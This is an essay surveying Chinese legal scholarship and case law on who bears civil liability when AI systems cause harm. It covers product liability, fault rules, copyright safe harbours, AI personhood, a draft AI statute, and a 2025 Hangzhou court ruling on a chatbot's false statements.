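No later work that discusses Hu's article on AI liability appears to be available online, so it is hard to tell whether it influenced anyone. Other Chinese scholars have proposed their own answers since 2020, and a court in Hangzhou decided part of the question in December 2025. These answers are best read as independent of Hu's, even where they agree with him.

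### Who should pay first?

Ning Jincheng (宁金成) and Li Ruisheng (李瑞升), in their 2021 article on AI and tort law, began by asking whether AI itself could be a legal subject, as most writers had before 2020. They thought a non-human entity should become a legal subject only if people need it to be one and it has its own will and property. In their view, companies meet all three conditions, but AI meets none. They considered AI a product because people manufacture it for sale.

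Ning and Li would add designers to the producers and sellers who already face product liability, because a separate company often writes the software and many accidents start with the software. The victim could claim from any of these parties, and whoever paid could recover the money from the party responsible. They imagined a self-driving car that has learned to drift and causes an accident while drifting into a parking space. The maker might object that it never taught the car to drift, but Ning and Li argued that the designer should not have let the car learn to do so.

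This scheme hardly covers the business that runs the AI. Ning and Li thought there was little point in making owners and users pay, because they can't prevent accidents when a machine makes its own decisions. Hu's work on platforms suggests the opposite. Ning and Li also wrote that liability would make designers, producers and operators more careful, but they left operators out of the rule they proposed. Suppose the delivery robot works as designed, and the app sends it along a crowded pavement just as a school lets out. The robot may have no defect, and Ning and Li's rule would make the app company liable only if it had designed the software itself.

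In a 2024 article on liability for AI applications, Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰) gave a "one-stop" principle as one reason not to make the developer the first party liable. This presumably means that victims shouldn't have to work out which of several companies wrote the faulty code before they can claim. So Zheng also focused on the businesses that deploy AI, but for the victim's convenience rather than because of a theory about how platforms produce things.

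Zheng also helped write Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), a draft statute that Chinese legal scholars circulated in March 2024. It is an academic proposal, not a government bill. Under the draft, a provider pays if its AI causes harm and the provider has failed in its duties under the law. A user, which can be a business, pays if it was at fault. If a defective product caused the harm, the victim can claim from the producer and seller instead, and a provider or user that has already paid can recover the money from them.

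In the delivery robot case, the trader would probably count as a user and be liable for neglecting the brakes. The app company would be the provider of a route-planning service, and the robot's maker would be liable for the sensor. Unlike Ning and Li's list, the draft's list includes the app company, although it has no separate category for platforms.

Some of the draft's other rules would suit Hu's economic argument. Regulators setting a fine would have to consider the offender's size, turnover and market share, and firms in official pilot schemes could get some relief from liability. The draft would also let victims claim directly from an insurer, but it only encourages companies to buy insurance. If an uninsured start-up's robot hit a pedestrian, compensation would still depend on whether the start-up had money.

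### Does the victim have to prove fault?

Ning and Li would make producers and designers strictly liable for defects. The victim would only have to show from the AI's behavior that its design caused the harm. The designer would then have to prove that the design was sound or didn't cause the accident.

They applied this to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving car hit in Arizona in 2018. They considered the car defective if it failed to detect her or detected her and reacted too slowly, but not if it detected her and could not have avoided her. Their version of strict liability therefore still depends on how well the machine should have performed. Under it, the passenger in Weaver's deer accident, where both cars did the safest thing available, would receive no compensation.

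Zheng proposed strict liability only for high-risk AI, with easier rules for the rest. The draft statute is milder, because even a provider of what it calls "critical AI" can escape liability by proving that it was not at fault.

Xu Rongling (徐榕岭, 2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* ("Conflicts and corrections in the attribution logic of AI tort legislation"), objected to grading liability by risk at all. The idea comes from the European Union's regulation of AI, and Xu thought it confused administrative law with tort law. In Xu's view, tort law should look at the kind of right the victim has lost. Under risk grading, two pedestrians with the same broken leg might have to prove different things because regulators had put the robot that injured one of them in a higher category. Xu accepted that AI can cause severe harm that is costly to investigate and hard to sue over, but would leave most of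 that problem to administrative law. This separates the two fields too sharply, since Chinese tort law already imposes strict liability on people who carry out highly dangerous operations.

Hong Wu kept fault as the general rule because it lets a court examine everyone's conduct. To help victims who can't see inside a company's systems, Wu favoured transparency duties and evidence disclosure rules over a broad presumption of fault. Under Wu's approach, a provider couldn't automatically escape liability by pointing to the safe harbour or to a user who directly caused the harm.

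Wu's approach is the easiest of these to combine with Hu's matching principle, because determining fault already involves examining what each business did and could have done. The app company would have to hand over its route records. But if the records showed that it had planned the route carefully, the pedestrian would have no claim against it.

### Is a generative AI company like a search engine?

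The safe harbour matters most in copyright, where Chinese courts have disagreed about when companies are liable for pictures their AI generates for users. Xiong Qi (熊琦, 2025) compared the cases in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("Copyright infringement liability of generative AI platforms"). One court held a company liable because it had no proper complaints channel, risk warnings or labels, and had not taken technical steps to stop its AI from producing pictures that closely resembled protected work. The Hangzhou Internet Court was more lenient in 2024, finding that a company had no general duty to check users' prompts in advance and was liable only if it was at fault for a specific infringement. An appeal court upheld that decision.

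China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI don't settle the question, because they define AI companies as service providers but also give them the responsibilities of content producers. Xiong argued that the content-producer rule serves public purposes such as national security and shouldn't be used to decide private copyright claims.

For copyright purposes, Xiong would treat the companies as network service providers, which the safe harbour covers. They don't store the infringing picture beforehand or decide what will be in it, and the user writes the prompt and chooses whether to publish the result. Xiong therefore compared them to search engines, which can't check every result in advance. A company would have a weaker defence if it steered users towards infringing prompts. It might also have to adjust its model if one prompt reliably produced infringing pictures.

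Hu would probably find this too close to the neutrality argument. A company that trained its own model made choices that affect every picture, as Xiong partly acknowledged. Xiong thought a company using somebody else's model takes no part in generating the content. Under Hu's principle, such a company's choice of model and its ability to filter output or suspend accounts would also matter.

Xiong and Hu do agree about small companies. Xiong warned that requiring too much filtering would raise their costs and lead platforms to block lawful material. But Xiong's analogy is hard to extend to physical injuries, because it depends on the user starting the process and receiving the result, and a pedestrian injured by a robot has done neither.

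### A new case for personhood

Some scholars still want to make AI a legal subject. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* ("Further exploration of AI's status as a fictional legal subject"), a 2024 article, defends the idea without claiming that machines have minds. It argues that lawmakers create legal subjects by analogy with human beings and to serve human interests, and that AI can meet both conditions. The article concludes that the only workable option is to treat AI as a subject by legal fiction, within limits. It proposes rules for creating and ending such subjects and for their property, liability and supervisors.

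The result depends on who the supervisor is, and the obvious candidate is the business that deploys the AI. If that business must pay when the AI's own property runs out, the victim ends up claiming from the party Hu would have started with. If it doesn't have to pay, it can leave the AI with very little money, which is the abuse Feng described in his dog example. Li Ling and colleagues rejected personhood for generative AI a year later, so the academic dispute is still open.

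### The chatbot and the 100,000 yuan

According to Li Shigong's *Can you sue AI for lying?* (2026), a man named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions in 2025, and it told him about a campus that did not exist. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot repeated the mistake. It also generated text saying that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot in that court for 9,999 yuan.

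The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The full judgment was not public in February 2026, but two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons described the court's reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). They called the case China's first on a provider's liability for false statements of this kind.

The court first found that the chatbot could not make a binding promise of its own, because Chinese law recognises only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations as civil subjects. The promise didn't bind the company either, because the chatbot was not its agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had programmed it to offer compensation. The court also thought that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because a chatbot's output is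 so uncertain.

Making the chatbot a legal person would probably not have helped Liang. If it had made the promise on its own behalf, it would have owed him 100,000 yuan but had no money to pay him. It might instead have acted as the company's agent, as Guo proposed for care robots. But an agent's unauthorized promise generally binds the company only if the other side had good reason to trust it, and the court found that Liang had no such reason.

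The court then held that the company was liable for the false information only if it was at fault, under the general rule in the Civil Code. It classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, because the chatbot's output has no stable quality standard that anyone could inspect. It also thought strict product liability would burden providers too heavily and slow innovation.

On this reasoning, Ning and Li's proposal would not cover chatbots but could still cover a physical robot. One accident might then fall under two rules. If the robot's sensor was defective, the maker would be strictly liable, but if the app's software chose a dangerous route, the pedestrian might have to prove that the app company was careless. The 2024 article *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* ("Updating the law on AI product liability") rejects physical form as the test and argues that even information an AI produces could sometimes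 count as a product.

The court thought the duty of care should change with the technology and its use. A provider must strictly review illegal and harmful content, but it does not have to guarantee that every answer is true, since checking them all is not feasible. It must clearly warn users about the service's limits. It must also use the industry's standard technical measures, so that the service is at least as reliable as the market average. The court would expect more in areas such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

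The company won because it had displayed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, had put its model through the required national security filing and assessment, and gave evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court also emphasised that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

Much of this fits Hu's approach. After deciding that the chatbot was not a legal subject, the court still had to examine the company's conduct, and it asked what the company could realistically control. The court's concern for innovation resembles Hu's case for lighter duties in new markets. But for a company that could easily do better, the market average is a lower standard than Hu's principle implies, especially if the whole industry is careless.

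The case doesn't test the harder parts of Hu's view. The same company built the model and ran the service, so the court did not have to choose between businesses. Liang had also seen the warnings, whereas a pedestrian would not see any. The company was barely a platform in Hu's sense, because it supplied the answers itself instead of connecting outside traders with customers.

### Several companies, or no platform

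Hu's main difficulty is that the developer, provider and user of an AI may be different parties. A small delivery company might rent a model from a large technology company and supply the robots to shops. Or it might download a free model and run it on its own computers. Then no platform is involved, and the model's developer can't see the robots or switch them off.

One reply, based on Hu's principle of control, is to ask what each party could have prevented. The developer chose how to train and test the model. The delivery company decided which streets the robots should use and whether to monitor them, and the shop may have overloaded a robot. Hu's article on platform regulation supports this approach because it treats a platform as a collection of services that regulators must examine separately.

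Hu also noticed that successful businesses on a platform can become "secondary platforms" and come into conflict with their host. In one of his examples, the messaging app WeChat ran a service that let readers tip writers. Apple treated the tips as in-app purchases, required readers to use its own payment system, and took a share.

A company that rents out an AI model can have similar power over the businesses that build on it. The scholars' draft would require the company to sign a contract with those businesses that covers usage limits, risks and liability. A large model company could use such a contract to pass most of the risk to a start-up, so the fairness check that Hu wanted for platforms' standard contracts would be useful here too. The contract should affect only how the companies share the cost, not whom the pedestrian can sue.

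Under the draft, liability normally falls on the business that builds on a foundation model (a general model that others adapt). The foundation model's provider shares liability if it knew or should have known of illegal use and failed to act, unless the model is open-source. The draft also excludes "free and open-source AI" from the law. It is unclear how far this exclusion would protect a delivery company that charges for a service built on a free model.

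Wu proposed a narrower exemption, only for non-commercial, fully open-source systems, and accepted that it might increase misuse. The 2024 article on product liability argued that no separate open-source defence was needed. Hu's principle partly supports an exemption for misuse after release, because the developer no longer controls the model by then. It gives much less support where the developer could have found a dangerous flaw before publishing the model.

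Assigning liability by control alone may still leave the pedestrian with three possible defendants and no way of knowing which one made the mistake. Zheng's one-stop principle would help by letting the pedestrian claim from the business that deployed the robot, which could then recover from the others according to what each had controlled.

Hu does not seem to have published a fuller answer since. The chapters of his *Dynamics in Chinese Digital Commons* (2024) cover topics such as property rights, labour and subcontracting, and none of their titles mentions AI or liability. According to Peking University Law School's page on the book, he studies how the internet became a mode of production to which the law must adjust, which is close to the theory in his 2018 and 2019 articles. His current interest in AI as "productive organization", listed in RegHorizon's profile, may bear on the problem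 more directly, because if several companies' AI systems organise the work between them, there may be no single business in charge.

### Legislation at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, China has no general AI law. Scholars had already published more than one draft when Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues discussed such a law in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility", 2024). Most academics in the field had come to favour legislating faster, but they still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and rules.

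Mei Xiaying (梅夏英, 2025) was more cautious in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("The fundamental issues of AI law"). Mei thought it was not quite time for a single AI statute, partly because a new law needs a distinct subject and method, which lawyers had not yet worked out.

*中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), a June 2026 article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), reports that the government has since committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving towards a draft. The article warns against building the law around a list of risks, because AI systems differ so much in their abilities and uses. For now, a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot would have to rely mainly on the Civil Code and existing product liability rules.
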